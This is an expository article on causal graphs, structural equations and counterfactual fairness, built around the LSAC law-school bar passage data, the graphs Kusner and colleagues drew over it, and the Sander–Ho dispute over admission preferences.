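# Causal graphs and structural equations in fairness analysis: the law-school example

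## Causal graphs, structural equations and counterfactual fairness

In research on algorithmic fairness, a causal model is a set of explicit assumptions about how a characteristic such as race or sex affects the records institutions use to judge people. Researchers write these assumptions as a diagram of arrows and a matching set of equations. They use the model to ask whether a prediction about a person would have changed if that person's race or sex had been different. The standard example comes from law-school admissions. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues predicted students' first-year grades from their college grades and entrance-test scores in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), and later papers have reused the example.

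Ever since its entrance test, the LSAT, began, the Law School Admission Council (LSAC) has studied how well LSAT scores and undergraduate grade-point averages (GPA), alone and together, predict a student's first-year average in law school (FYA). A school can have the two numbers combined into a single admission index. LSAC's 2020 guide lists six options for schools, including having no index.

The scores may themselves reflect unequal treatment. If members of one group mostly attended worse-funded schools, or if teachers marked their work down, their GPA and LSAT scores would understate what they could do. A predictor trained on those scores would carry the difference into its forecasts. The forecasts might still be accurate, because the same treatment could continue in law school and lower FYA as well. Kusner and colleagues suspect social bias in all three measures. An analyst cannot tell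 from the scores alone how much of a gap between groups comes from such treatment, and also needs to know how the scores came about. Silva, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, gives this as the reason for bringing causal concepts into fairness in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024).

### The parts of a causal model

Kusner and colleagues follow the computer scientist Judea Pearl and define a causal model as a triple (U, V, F). V is the set of observed variables, such as race, sex, GPA and LSAT. U is the set of latent variables, which nobody has measured and which nothing in V affects. F is a set of functions, one for each observed variable:

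Vᵢ = fᵢ(parents of Vᵢ, Uᵢ)

A structural equation is a rule that produces a variable from its parents, which are its direct causes among the observed variables, and from Uᵢ, which stands for any latent variables that also enter the equation. Often the latent part is an error term that covers every cause the model leaves out. A latent variable can also have a name and a meaning, as "knowledge" does in the law-school model, and enter several equations at once. With a probability distribution for U, the model can generate a whole population by drawing latent values for each person and then working through the equations in order.

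To build the causal graph from the equations, the analyst draws an arrow from one variable to another whenever the first appears in the equation for the second (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018, *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*). If no path along the arrows leads from a variable back to itself, the graph is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. A variable is a descendant of A if following the arrows forward from A leads to it, and A is then its ancestor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) also counts every variable as a descendant of itself, which is useful here because it keeps A out of its own non-descendants.

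The encyclopedia's example of a gas grill makes the division of work between graph and equations plain. The gas level runs from 0 to 3, the igniter is 0 or 1, and the equation for the flame is

Flame = Gas level × Igniter

The graph has one arrow into Flame from each of the two causes. On a cheaper grill, the flame might burn low whenever gas is flowing and someone presses the igniter, however far the knob is turned. That grill would have the same graph, because the arrows show only which variables affect which. The equations specify how strongly and in what combination. Leaving out an arrow is as much an assumption as drawing one. A graph with no arrow from sex to LSAT, for example, represents the assumption that sex has no direct effect on LSAT.

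### A toy model and its repair

A miniature model from Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, shows how little a graph settles. It has a protected attribute a, a latent variable u and an observed variable x:

- a is 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 0;
- u follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1;
- x follows a Poisson distribution with rate a × u.

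A Poisson distribution is a distribution over the counts 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its single parameter, the rate, is the average count, so it cannot be negative.

The graph, a → x ← u, is sound, but the equation for x fails for 15% of the population. It gives x a Poisson distribution, whose rate cannot be negative. For the 70% of people with a = 0, the rate is 0, so x is 0 whatever their u. For the other 30%, the rate is u, a standard normal variable, which is negative half the time. Rosenblatt and Witter give the formulas only in passing, to illustrate their notation, and none of their results depends on them.

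The usual repair is to put the rate inside an exponential, which is always positive. Kusner and colleagues do this in one version of their law-school model, where LSAT follows a Poisson distribution whose rate is the exponential of a weighted sum of knowledge, race and sex. But there is more than one way to put an exponential into the toy model:

| Rate of x | When a = 0 | When a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
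| a × u | 0 for everyone | u, which is negative for half the group |
| exp(a × u) | 1 for everyone | exp(u) |
| exp(b + c × a + d × u) | exp(b + d × u) | exp(b + c + d × u) |

Both exponential versions run without error, but they make very different assumptions. If u is knowledge and x is a test score, exp(a × u) implies that knowledge makes no difference to the scores of anyone with a = 0. Under the weighted sum, with d positive, knowledge raises expected scores in both groups, and membership of group 1 multiplies each member's rate by the same factor, exp(c), which is about 0.61 if c is −0.5. All three rows of the table share one graph, so Rosenblatt and Witter ask the domain expert who helps to build a model for both the direction of each arrow and the family of distributions that generates each variable.

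A Poisson distribution with this rate leaves x partly to chance, whereas a structural equation in the strict sense returns a single value. Loftus and colleagues describe a standard way to move this randomness into a latent error term e, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The value of x is then the smallest count whose cumulative probability is at least e, so a, u and e together determine x exactly.

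### Interventions and counterfactuals

An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations alone. If the grill is on high and someone intervenes to set Flame = 1, the gas level stays at 3 and the meat comes out rare. The intervention affects only Flame and its descendants. In the toy model, setting a = 1 for everyone changes x for many people but leaves everyone's u unchanged.

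Intervening on a variable differs from observing it. Loftus and colleagues use three variables in which Z affects both A and Y, and A affects Y. Let every coefficient equal 1:

A = Z + U_A  
Y = A + Z + U_Y

Here Z, U_A and U_Y are independent standard normal variables. If an experimenter sets A to a, the average of Y is a. Among people observed to have A = a, the average of Y is 1.5a, because a high A is also evidence of a high Z, and Z raises Y directly. When a model omits a shared cause like Z, the resulting error is called unmeasured confounding.

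A counterfactual is the value a variable would have taken for the same individual if another variable had been different, so it is narrower than an intervention on a population. A causal model represents an individual as one setting u of the latent variables. To compute the counterfactual, the analyst first infers u from the individual's record, then solves the altered equations for that same u.

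Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, use a bet to distinguish questions about interventions from questions about counterfactuals. A player can win $10,000 by correctly calling a coin toss, but calls heads and loses. As a policy, calling heads has the same expected winnings as calling tails, so the effect of the intervention is zero. But on this toss the coin came down tails, so calling tails would have won the player $10,000. The missing outcome is easy to deduce in this bet, but generally it is not, and nobody ever observes both of one person's outcomes. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

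Structural equations determine counterfactuals that a causal graph leaves open, but different equations can give different counterfactuals while agreeing on everything anyone could measure. De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, constructs a fictitious drug trial with doses T between 0 and 10 and a health score Y. The average score at dose T is m(T) = 10 sin(πT/14), and individual scores vary around it with a standard normal error U. The equation could be Y = m(T) + U at all doses, or it could be Y = m(T) + U for doses below 5 and Y = m(T) − U for doses above 5. Since U is symmetric around zero, both versions give the same graph, the same data and the same result for every experiment.

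Alice, a patient, received dose 4 and scored 5, when the average at that dose is about 7.8. Her score at dose 6, where the average is about 9.7, would depend on what happens to her error. If the error keeps its sign, she would still be 2.8 points below average and score 6.9. If the sign flips, she would be 2.8 points above average and score 12.6. No trial can decide between these answers. Most people would find the equation that keeps the sign more natural, but that is the analyst's judgement about the world and doesn't come from the data. Kusner and colleagues say much the same of their own models, and call the untestable parts conjectures.

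Analysts also have to choose which latent terms to hold fixed. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) keeps a person's main latent variable but redraws the remaining noise for the counterfactual, because it treats this noise as outside disturbances, such as a neighbour who distracts a student from homework. Under the 2017 procedure, the student would face the same distraction in the actual and counterfactual cases.

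### One person or two

A counterfactual comparison changes the value of A for one person and checks whether the prediction changes. It is easy to confuse with the more familiar comparison of two people who have identical scores but different values of A. Kusner and colleagues show in their supplement why the two comparisons can give different results. Take the structural equation X = A + U, with A equal to 0 or 1, and a predictor that returns U. An applicant with A = 1 and X = 3 must have U = 2. Had this applicant belonged to the other group, X would have been 2, but U and the prediction would still have been 2. Comparing this applicant with another who has A = 0 and X = 3 may look like evidence of discrimination, because the second applicant must have U = 3 and so receives a different prediction despite the identical score.

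The matched pair are two people who reached the same score from different starting points. Silva adds that if the protected attribute A affects X, one person will not in general have the same X under both values of A, so changing A while holding X fixed does not describe what would have happened to that person if A had been different.

### Three definitions of fairness

Let Y be the outcome, Ŷ the predicted outcome, A the protected attribute and X the other observed attributes. Kusner and colleagues compare their criterion with several older ones, two of which matter most for the law-school example.

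**Fairness through unawareness** requires that the predictor leave A out of its inputs.

**Demographic parity** requires that predictions have the same distribution in every protected group: P(Ŷ | A = 0) = P(Ŷ | A = 1).

**Counterfactual fairness** requires that, for every x and a, every possible prediction y and every other value a′ that A could take,

P(Ŷ(a, U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′, U) = y | X = x, A = a)

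The definition considers a person whose record shows attributes x and group a, and uses that record to infer what the person's latent variables could be. Given those latent variables, each prediction must be exactly as probable had the person's group been a′ as it is with the actual group a. The part after the vertical bar is the same on both sides because it is evidence about one real person. Only the value assigned to A in the equations changes. The criterion remains in use, and *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) restates it and describes how to measure departures from it by counting how many predictions change from negative to positive, and how many from positive to negative, when A changes.

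Unawareness can fail the counterfactual test in a simple case. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, an insurer wants to predict accidents Y. Aggressive driving U causes accidents and also a taste for red cars, X. Members of one racial group like red cars more often but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. In linear form, X = αA + βU and Y = γU. A regression that uses only X predicts λX for some nonzero λ, so a driver's premium would shift by λα(a′ − a) if the driver's race changed from a to a′ and nothing about the driving did. Give the regression both X and A, and least squares arrives at

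Ŷ = (γ/β)X − (αγ/β)A

Substituting αA + βU for X gives Ŷ = γU. The effect of race cancels, so the predictor that uses race is the counterfactually fair one. This result depends on race having no effect on accidents. If the outcome equation is instead Y = γU + ηA, the same regression gives Ŷ = γU + ηA, and the prediction changes with A. Kusner and colleagues' model of the law-school data falls into this second case, because race and sex affect FYA in it.

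Demographic parity can hold even when every individual's forecast depends on their group, as an example slightly adapted from Loftus and colleagues shows. Suppose an application form records a trait that half of each group has and that A does not affect. A predictor forecasts success for members of group 1 who have the trait and for members of group 0 who lack it. Half of each group gets the good forecast, so demographic parity holds. Yet every applicant would have received the opposite forecast in the other group. Rosenblatt and Witter disagree with Silva about whether demographic parity and counterfactual fairness still coincide in most practical cases.

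A variation on the same construction shows a limit of the counterfactual definition. If the computer tosses a coin for each applicant instead of reading the trait from the form, each forecast has probability one half whichever group the applicant belongs to. The two distributions therefore match and the predictor satisfies the definition, although for any given toss, changing A would still flip the forecast. Kusner and colleagues considered a stricter version, which requires the two predictions to be equal with probability one. They kept the weaker version, partly because they doubted that such extra randomness is unfair. Silva regards the cases where the versions differ as practically useless, and the two versions are equivalent for predictors that compute a fixed function of non-descendants of A.

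### Predictors built from non-descendants

The most direct way to satisfy counterfactual fairness is to make the predictor a function only of non-descendants of A. A lemma in the 2017 paper by Kusner and colleagues shows that any such predictor is counterfactually fair, and its proof uses only the definitions above.

1. Fix one setting u of the latent variables, and compare the model after the intervention A = a with the model after the intervention A = a′. The two sets of equations differ only in the line for A.
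2. Because the graph has no loops, one can list the variables so that parents always come before their children. Go down the list and consider each non-descendant W of A.
3. If W is latent, its value is part of u and is the same in both models.
4. If W is observed, none of its parents can be A or a descendant of A, since W would then be a descendant too. All its parents are therefore non-descendants, and by the earlier steps they have the same values in both models. The equation for W and its latent terms are also the same, so W is the same.
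5. A predictor that uses only such variables therefore gives the same prediction under a and a′, for this u and for every other u.
6. Whatever distribution over u the evidence X = x and A = a implies, the two distributions of predictions must then be identical, which is the definition.

The converse does not hold. The insurer's regression uses both A and its descendant X, but it is still counterfactually fair because A's direct contribution to the prediction cancels its contribution through X. This cancellation depends on exact coefficients, and Kusner and colleagues do not expect it in general.

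Passing the test does not show that a predictor is good. Silva points out that a predictor that ignores the applicant and flips a coin passes. A predictor that uses an ancestor of the protected attribute A also passes. If A is race and the graph has an arrow from mother's race to race, then mother's race is a non-descendant of A, so the lemma permits it as an input. The 2017 paper advises anyone troubled by this to add mother's race to the protected attributes. Silva insists that the definition does not require this, because people have to decide which attributes to protect before applying any formula.

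Kusner and colleagues believe that race and sex affect GPA, LSAT and FYA. All three would then be descendants of the protected attributes, so the lemma rules out using them directly in the law-school predictor and leaves only latent variables as inputs. These are unmeasured, so the analyst must infer them from race, sex and the scores using the structural equations, and any error in those equations carries over into the predictor.

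## Describing the law-school data and drawing their causal graph

LSAC collected the data behind the law-school example in response to a dispute over affirmative action. In the late 1980s, critics of affirmative action in American law schools argued that most of the minority students admitted under it dropped out or failed the bar examination, the licensing test for lawyers. Their evidence was mostly anecdotal, but nobody had national figures to check it against. In 1989 LSAC's board agreed to fund a study that would follow one entering class through law school and into the profession. Wightman (1998), in *LSAC National Longitudinal Bar Passage Study*, reported that among participants with known bar results, 94.8% of all participants and 84.7% of participants of colour eventually passed.

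### Recruitment and records

The study followed students who entered law school in fall 1991. LSAC invited the 172 accredited law schools on the US mainland, and 163 took part. Of the roughly 40,000 students who started law school that year, 29,234 returned a questionnaire at the start of their first year, and 27,478 of those also signed a form that let LSAC collect their law-school grades and bar results. The study covers roughly 70% of the class, and all of its participants volunteered.

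LSAC took LSAT scores and undergraduate grades from its own files. The law schools supplied grades and graduation records, and 36 of the 50 bar jurisdictions supplied examination results. For the other 14, LSAC relied on the law schools and on published lists of people who had passed. The questionnaire's topics included parents' education and occupations, family income during high school, paid work and career plans. *A Forked River Runs Through Law School* (Clydesdale, 2004) reports that a smaller group of 6,758 students at 90 schools received three more surveys, on topics such as the quality of teaching and discrimination in law school.

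Before releasing the data, LSAC destroyed the links between students, schools and states. Clydesdale attributes this to confidentiality agreements. Sander and Steinbuch (2020), in *Mismatch and Bar Passage*, object that LSAC was protecting law schools from lawsuits over racial preferences. They have a stake in this, since they argue that large preferences harm the students who receive them and wanted the data to test that claim. The public data show only which of six clusters a student's law school belongs to. Wightman formed the clusters from seven characteristics, including a school's size, cost, selectivity and median LSAT score.

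### Enrolled students, not applicants

Many papers call these records admissions data. *Avoiding Resentment Via Monotonic Fairness* (2019) does so, *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) calls them admission records, and *Disentangled Representation with Causal Constraints for Counterfactual Fairness* (2022) refers to admissions information. In *FairPFN* (2025), Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues even describe predicted first-year grades as admission probabilities.

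The name is wrong because everyone in the study had already enrolled in law school. The data can show how enrolled students went on to perform, but not how schools choose applicants, because they include nobody who was rejected or turned down an offer. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness* (Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic, 2022) more accurately describes the intended use as training a predictor on people who attended law school and then applying it to new applicants.

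Real admissions data with the same name add to the confusion. Project SEAPHE gathered records from public law schools for classes that entered in the mid-2000s. *Fair Normalizing Flows* (2021) uses more than 100,000 applications to 25 law schools from this project, but credits the data to Wightman. *fairret* (2023) uses 65,535 applications, of which about a quarter succeeded. That is exactly the number of rows an old Excel sheet can hold below its header, so the file may have lost some records. *Fair Classification via Transformer Neural Networks* (2022) mentions that Project SEAPHE also hosts the bar passage data, which may be why the two datasets were confused. As these papers describe them, the admissions files include decisions but not first-year grades, the reverse of the bar passage data.

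### Why the number of students varies

Kusner and colleagues use data on 21,790 students, 5,688 fewer than gave consent. Their description of the data does not explain the difference, but a copy of the file in circulation partly does. It has 21,791 rows, with row numbers up to 27,476, so someone evidently deleted some participants from the full set. Every remaining row has an LSAT score, an undergraduate GPA, a first-year grade and what appears to be a pass or fail on the student's first bar examination. The pass rate is 88.8%, close to the 88.6% that Wightman reports for first attempts. The 21,790 are therefore most likely the students with complete records, including a bar result, and exclude people who left law school early.

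The deletions do not look random. First-year grades in the study average zero by construction, but in this file they average about 0.10, so the missing students must have had lower grades on average. Dropping out would also remove more students from some groups than from others. Clydesdale reports that 12.4% of African American students left during the first year, compared with 5.5% of white students.

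Other papers use different releases of the data or clean it differently. *Fair Generalized Linear Models with a Convex Penalty* (2022) uses a version that also records whether students attended full time. *Reducing Disparate Exposure in Ranking* (2018) covers almost the same number of students as the 2017 paper, but mislabels their undergraduate grades as high-school grades.

| Students | Source | Likely meaning |
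|---|---|---|
| 27,478 | Wightman | Everyone who consented |
| 23,103 | Wightman | Graduates with a known bar result |
| 22,407 | *Fair Generalized Linear Models with a Convex Penalty* | Another release; 22,368 have complete records |
| 21,792 | *Reducing Disparate Exposure in Ranking* | Nearly the same file as in 2017 |
| 21,790 | Kusner and colleagues | Complete records, including a bar result |
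| 20,798 | *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* | A cleaned version with 12 attributes |
| about 17,400 | *Avoiding Resentment Via Monotonic Fairness* | A training set, since 80% of 21,790 is 17,432 |

The papers also differ in what they predict. *Fair Classification via Transformer Neural Networks*, for example, predicts who will pass the bar, so its accuracy figures are not comparable with those for first-year grades. Software settings can also alter the data. By default, AIF360, a toolkit for fairness research, reduces race to white or black and fills in missing gender as female.

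### How the scores are scaled

LSAT scores in the study use the 10-to-48 scale that was in effect from June 1982 to February 1991. (The present scale runs from 120 to 180.) The entering class of 1991 had a mean score of 36.5 and a standard deviation of 5.7. The undergraduate GPA scale goes up to 4.2, and the mean GPA is 3.2. Neither a student's LSAT score nor their undergraduate GPA depends on which law school they attended.

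First-year grades do depend on it, because LSAC released them only in standardised form:

FYA = (student's first-year average − mean at that law school) / standard deviation at that law school

The mean and standard deviation cover only the study's participants at the school. Clydesdale again gives confidentiality as the reason for standardising the grades. Another reason is that law schools use different grading scales, which is why Wightman standardised final law-school grades in the same way.

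A student's FYA therefore measures standing among classmates. If two law schools set the same exam, and scores average 80 at the first and 65 at the second with a standard deviation of 5 at both, a student who scores 75 would have an FYA of −1 at the first school and +2 at the second. Wightman warns that a standardised grade of 0 at one school looks the same as a 0 at any other, however much the schools differ. They differ a lot, with a typical median LSAT score of about 42 in the highest-scoring cluster and 29 in the lowest.

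As a partial remedy, Wightman used LSAT and GPA to predict each student's standardised grade, averaged the predictions within each school, and added that average to the grade of every student there. This slightly raised the correlation between grades and passing the bar, from 0.38 to 0.41. Users of the public data cannot repeat the adjustment because they do not know which school each student attended. It would also not suit the law-school example because, as Clydesdale points out, anyone who adjusts grades using LSAT and GPA can no longer treat those two as independent predictors of the grades.

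Standardising FYA but not LSAT also weakens the relationship between them. Suppose that one more LSAT point goes with an increase of β in FYA among students at the same school, and that β is the same everywhere. The average FYA is zero at every school, however high its LSAT scores, so a regression of FYA on LSAT across all schools will find a slope of only

β × (variance of LSAT within schools) / (total variance of LSAT)

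Differences between the six clusters account for a little under a quarter of the variance in LSAT scores, by a rough calculation from Wightman's cluster figures. The slope would shrink by about the same fraction, and by more if schools within a cluster also differ. Clydesdale looked for this kind of underestimate by analysing each cluster separately and found no sign of it. But each cluster contains many schools, so this check could detect only part of the problem.

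### The two graphs of 2017

Kusner and colleagues use five columns of the data: race, sex, GPA, LSAT and FYA. They draw two causal graphs over these columns, and the graphs differ only in their latent variables.

| Cause | Knowledge graph | Error-term graph |
|---|---|---|
| Race (R) | Arrows to GPA, LSAT and FYA | Arrows to GPA, LSAT and FYA |
| Sex (S) | Arrows to GPA, LSAT and FYA | Arrows to GPA, LSAT and FYA |
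| Knowledge (K) | Arrows to GPA, LSAT and FYA | Absent |
| Error terms | Not drawn | One arrow each: ε_G to GPA, ε_L to LSAT, ε_F to FYA |

In the error-term graph, the three error terms may be correlated with one another but not with race or sex. In the knowledge graph, K is independent of race and sex.

The nine arrows in the knowledge graph are fairly weak assumptions, because an arrow allows for an effect of any size, even one close to zero. Kusner and colleagues made most of their strong assumptions by leaving arrows out.

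### What the arrows mean

The arrow from race to GPA allows a student's undergraduate grades to depend on race even when knowledge stays the same. For example, professors might mark down the work of one group, or members of a group might need paid work that leaves them less time for their courses. The arrow from race to LSAT does the same for the test score, and could represent biased questions or unequal access to test preparation. Each arrow combines all the effects of race on GPA or LSAT that don't act through knowledge, so the graph does not separate these causes.

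The arrows from sex to GPA and LSAT work in the same way. Women in the study have higher undergraduate grades than men but lower LSAT scores. A difference in knowledge alone could not produce this pattern, since more knowledge should raise both. So at least one of the two arrows from sex must represent a real effect, unless the pattern comes from something outside the graph, such as which men and women go to law school.

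The arrows from race and sex to FYA represent effects on a student's standing among classmates. Clydesdale argues that stigma in law school lowers minority students' performance. The arrow from race could represent this effect, but because FYA is a relative measure, the arrow also includes any effect of race on which school a student attends. African American students had first-year grades about one standard deviation below the average at their schools. Sander and Steinbuch attribute such low grades to admission preferences, which place students among classmates with higher entrance scores, though other scholars dispute this. The arrow is consistent with both explanations, and an analyst who does not know which school each student attended has little chance of telling them apart.

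The three arrows from knowledge explain why students who do well on one measure tend to do well on the others. In the knowledge graph, they are the only explanation for students of the same race and sex. The tendency is fairly weak in the data, with Wightman reporting a correlation of 0.25 between LSAT and undergraduate GPA. If we ignore race and sex and assume a linear model in which K matters equally for both scores, the correlation of each score with K would be √0.25 = 0.5. Knowledge would then account for a quarter of the variation in each score, and the rest would come from chance and from causes that affect only one score.

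In the error-term graph, no single variable stands for knowledge. Each error term represents everything that affects a score apart from race and sex, including ability, effort and a headache on test day. A correlation between ε_G and ε_L means some of these causes affect both GPA and LSAT, but the analyst does not have to name them or assume there is only one. In exchange, Kusner and colleagues make the stricter assumption that each equation adds the error term to the effects of race and sex.

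### What the missing arrows rule out

The knowledge graph has no arrow from race to knowledge (K), so a student's knowledge would have been the same had their race been different. K is also independent of race, so it has the same distribution in every racial group. This is a strong assumption given the gaps in the scores. According to Sander and Steinbuch, African American entrants at the time had LSAT scores about one standard deviation below those of white entrants, or between five and six points on the old scale. Under the graph, this gap must come entirely through the arrow from race to LSAT, not from a difference in knowledge.

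"Knowledge" is a poor name for K. If members of one group mostly attended worse-funded schools and learned less there, then race did affect what they know. To be independent of race, K has to be something unequal schooling didn't affect, more like potential than learning. An analyst who means knowledge in the everyday sense should add an arrow from race to K. K would then be a descendant of race, and the lemma about non-descendants would no longer justify a predictor based on it. The missing arrow from sex to knowledge raises the same issue for men and women. The error-term graph doesn't use the word "knowledge", but it has the same problem because its error terms must also be independent of race and sex.

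No arrows point into race or sex either. Fawkes and colleagues use the term ancestral closure for the assumption that the protected attributes have no observed cause, and no unobserved cause that they share with another variable in the graph. They find it reasonable for sex, since nothing else in a student's record could have caused it. It is less obvious for race, because the race of a student's parents affects the student's race and may also have affected the family's income and where it lived, and through these the student's grades.

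The absence of an arrow from GPA to LSAT means that changing a student's college grades would not change the test score. If a registrar raised someone's GPA by mistake, this would not help that person answer LSAT questions. What the student learned in college may well improve the score, but the graph represents that as an effect of knowledge on both measures. However, grades could still affect the score, since a student with disappointing grades might prepare harder for the LSAT to make up for them. In that case, a lower GPA would cause a higher LSAT score.

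There is no arrow from GPA or LSAT to FYA, which may surprise admissions officers more, since they use both to predict FYA. But GPA and LSAT can predict FYA without affecting it. In the knowledge graph, a high LSAT score goes with a high FYA because knowledge affects both, so a student who gained five LSAT points through a marking error would do no better in law school as a result.

Such a student might do worse, because five extra points could get them into a more selective school, where the same work would earn a lower rank and so a lower FYA. Since law schools choose students largely by LSAT and GPA, both scores can affect FYA through the school attended. The graph rules this effect out because it has neither a node for the school nor a direct arrow from LSAT or GPA to FYA. This omission is more serious because LSAC standardised the grades in a way that makes FYA depend on classmates by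 definition.

### Family income and the admission decision

Leaving a variable out of a graph does not always matter. If a cause affects only one score and is unrelated to race or sex, the error term for that score can absorb it. If a cause lies on a path from race to a score, the arrow from race to that score can represent it. Family income is harder to leave out, because it may affect all three scores and varies among students of the same race.

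Data on students' socioeconomic background were available. Wightman combined family income with parents' education and occupations into an index of socioeconomic status, which had a correlation of 0.19 with LSAT scores. A version of the data on RDocumentation, a site that documents software for the statistical language R, includes family income in five brackets, along with the law-school cluster and full-time status.

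Suppose that, within each racial group, students from richer families get more tutoring and do better on GPA, LSAT and FYA as a result. In the knowledge graph, only K can represent a cause that raises all three scores among students of the same race and sex, so a student with expensive tutors would appear to have more knowledge even if the tutors taught only how to take tests. In the error-term graph, the correlated error terms would include the same advantage. Neither graph can separate what a student knows from what the family paid for, and a predictor based on K or on the error terms would reward both.

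Both graphs also omit the admission decision. Schools base it on GPA and LSAT, and many also consider race. Every enrolled student was admitted, so the decision does not vary in the data, but restricting the data to admitted students can create a link between race and knowledge that does not exist among applicants.

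## Finding grounds for each arrow in the graph

The analyst needs help from someone who knows how law schools work, because that determines whether family income or the admission decision belongs in the graph. This expert has to choose the variables, give each arrow a direction, say which pairs of variables have no arrow between them, and pick a family of distributions for each equation.

### Questions for the expert

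Plecko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, recommend taking each variable in turn and asking what might enter its equation. An arrow means only that an effect is possible, so an expert who is unsure should draw one. The six variables in the knowledge graph form 15 pairs, nine of which have an arrow. An expert would have to defend the absence of an arrow in each of the other six.

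Timing settles the direction of many arrows, since race and sex come before every score and students take the LSAT before they get law-school grades. In other cases, the expert can imagine an experiment that changes one variable and leaves everything else alone, such as a marking error that gives a student five extra LSAT points. The expert should also ask whether something outside the graph affects both variables. Six variables allow 3,781,503 different DAGs, so the task is larger than it may look.

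### What the data can refute

An analyst can sometimes test a missing arrow against data. If A affects C only through B, as in A → B → C, then A and C should be unrelated among people with the same value of B. If they are still related, the graph is wrong. But the graphs A ← B ← C and A ← B → C have the same implication, so an analyst cannot tell from data on these three variables which of the three graphs is right. In the graph A → B ← C, by contrast, A and C are unrelated overall but become related among people with the same value of B.

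Plecko and Bareinboim give two models of university admissions that produce the same gap between men and women. X is 1 for men and 0 for women, D is 1 for applicants to departments that suit the first model's higher admission rate, and Y is 1 for admitted applicants. In both models, the probability that D = 1 is 0.5 + 0.2X. The models differ in the probability of admission:

First model: P(Y = 1) = 0.1 + 0.7D  
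Second model: P(Y = 1) = 0.1 + 0.14X

In the first model, the university ignores sex, but men apply more often to the departments that admit more people, which produces a gap of 0.7 × 0.2 = 14 percentage points. In the second, the university favours men directly by the same 14 points. An analyst could distinguish the models with a table of admissions by sex and department, because the first model implies equal rates for men and women within each department. Even then, the analyst has to assume that no hidden variable affects both department and admission. If the women in a department were better qualified than the men, the university could favour men and still admit both at equal rates.

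In the knowledge graph, the data can test only one of the six missing arrows in this way, the one between race and sex. Race and sex also have no common cause in the graph, so they should be unrelated among the students. The data can't test the missing arrows from race and sex to knowledge, because nobody measured knowledge. The other three missing arrows, between GPA, LSAT and FYA, imply that these scores are unrelated among students of the same race, sex and knowledge, but nobody can identify students with the same knowledge.

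Distributions are easier to check, as the Poisson version of the 2017 equation for LSAT shows. A Poisson distribution's variance equals its mean, and mixing students with different rates can only raise the variance above the mean. The mean LSAT score is 36.5, so the variance should be at least that large, but Wightman's standard deviation of 5.7 gives a variance of about 32.5. The Poisson equation therefore cannot be exactly right for these students, whatever the effects of knowledge, race and sex.

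### An expert dispute over law schools

Legal scholars and economists have used the bar passage study to argue about whether attending a more selective law school harms some students. In 2004 Richard Sander, a law professor at UCLA, argued that racial preferences in admissions do harm of this kind. In the study, black students were four times as likely as white students to fail the bar on their first attempt. Sander (2005), in *Mismeasuring the Mismatch*, attributes about half of the gap in results to differences in entering credentials. Sander's "mismatch" hypothesis explains the rest by a chain of causes:

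racial preference → more selective school → lower grades → failing the bar

Sander's main evidence came from regressions that predicted bar passage from law-school grades, the school's tier, LSAT, college GPA, race and sex. The tiers are Wightman's six clusters, which Sander uses as a rough measure of prestige. Grades predicted passing much more strongly than tier did. Black and white students with similar grades, schools and entering credentials had almost identical bar results.

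Ho (2005), in *Why Affirmative Action Does Not Cause Black Students To Fail the Bar*, objected that these regressions hold law-school grades constant. Grades are a descendant of tier on Sander's own account, so holding them constant removes the effect being studied. Ho compares this to studying whether smoking kills people while holding their lung health constant.

Ho instead matched students who had the same race, sex, LSAT score and college GPA (to a tenth of a point) but attended schools in adjacent tiers. Black students at the higher-tier schools were about as likely to pass the bar as their matches. But each comparison included only 29 to 247 black students, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

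Sander replied with a structural equation model of 1,255 black students. On a standardised scale, the effect of tier on grades was −0.555 and the effect of grades on first-time bar passage was 0.351. The product of these, −0.195, is the effect of tier on bar passage through grades. Tier also had a direct effect on bar passage of +0.122, so its net effect was −0.073.

In a further reply, *Affirmative Action's Affirmative Actions* (2005), Ho used this model against Sander. Its arrows run from tier to grades to bar passage, so using it means accepting that grades come after tier. The net effect of tier is also what a regression without grades would estimate. Ho ran that regression on Sander's original outcome, whether students eventually passed the bar, and found an effect indistinguishable from zero. For first-time passage, Ho put the size of the effect at about 2.4 percentage points, with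 a margin of error of 2.5.

The knowledge graph suggests a further problem with Sander's split between direct and indirect effects. Let T be tier, G grades, B bar passage and K an unmeasured ability that affects both grades and bar passage. Leaving out the control variables, suppose that

G = −0.555T + K  
B = bG + cT + dK

Since K = G + 0.555T, a regression of B on G and T gives a coefficient of b + d for grades and c + 0.555d for tier. Sander's results therefore imply b + d = 0.351 and c + 0.555d = 0.122. If ability has no separate effect on bar passage, then d = 0 and Sander's split is right. But if grades only reveal ability and have no effect of their own, then b = 0, d = 0.351 and c = −0.073, and the whole effect of tier is direct. Both cases give the same regression coefficients and the same net effect of tier, −0.073, so the regression can't show which is right.

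Sander's best objection to Ho also concerns hidden causes. Most applicants go to the most elite school that accepts them, so if two students have the same scores, the one at the higher-ranked school probably had other strengths that the school noticed. Those strengths could also help the student pass the bar, which would hide any harm caused by attending that school. Ho answers that the same problem would undermine Sander's regressions, and that the bias could run the other way. If students from higher-tier schools more often take the bar in jurisdictions where it is harder to pass, such as California, any benefit of attending those schools could be hidden.

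Other critics chose different comparisons. In *Does affirmative action reduce the number of black lawyers?*, Ayres and Brooks (2005) compared each student's tier with that of the median white student with similar entering credentials. They also studied students admitted to their first-choice school, which should reduce hidden differences of the kind Sander describes. They were not persuaded that affirmative action reduces the number of black lawyers, and said so again in 2022, with a third author, in *Affirmative Action Still Hasn't Been Shown to Reduce the Number of Black Lawyers*.

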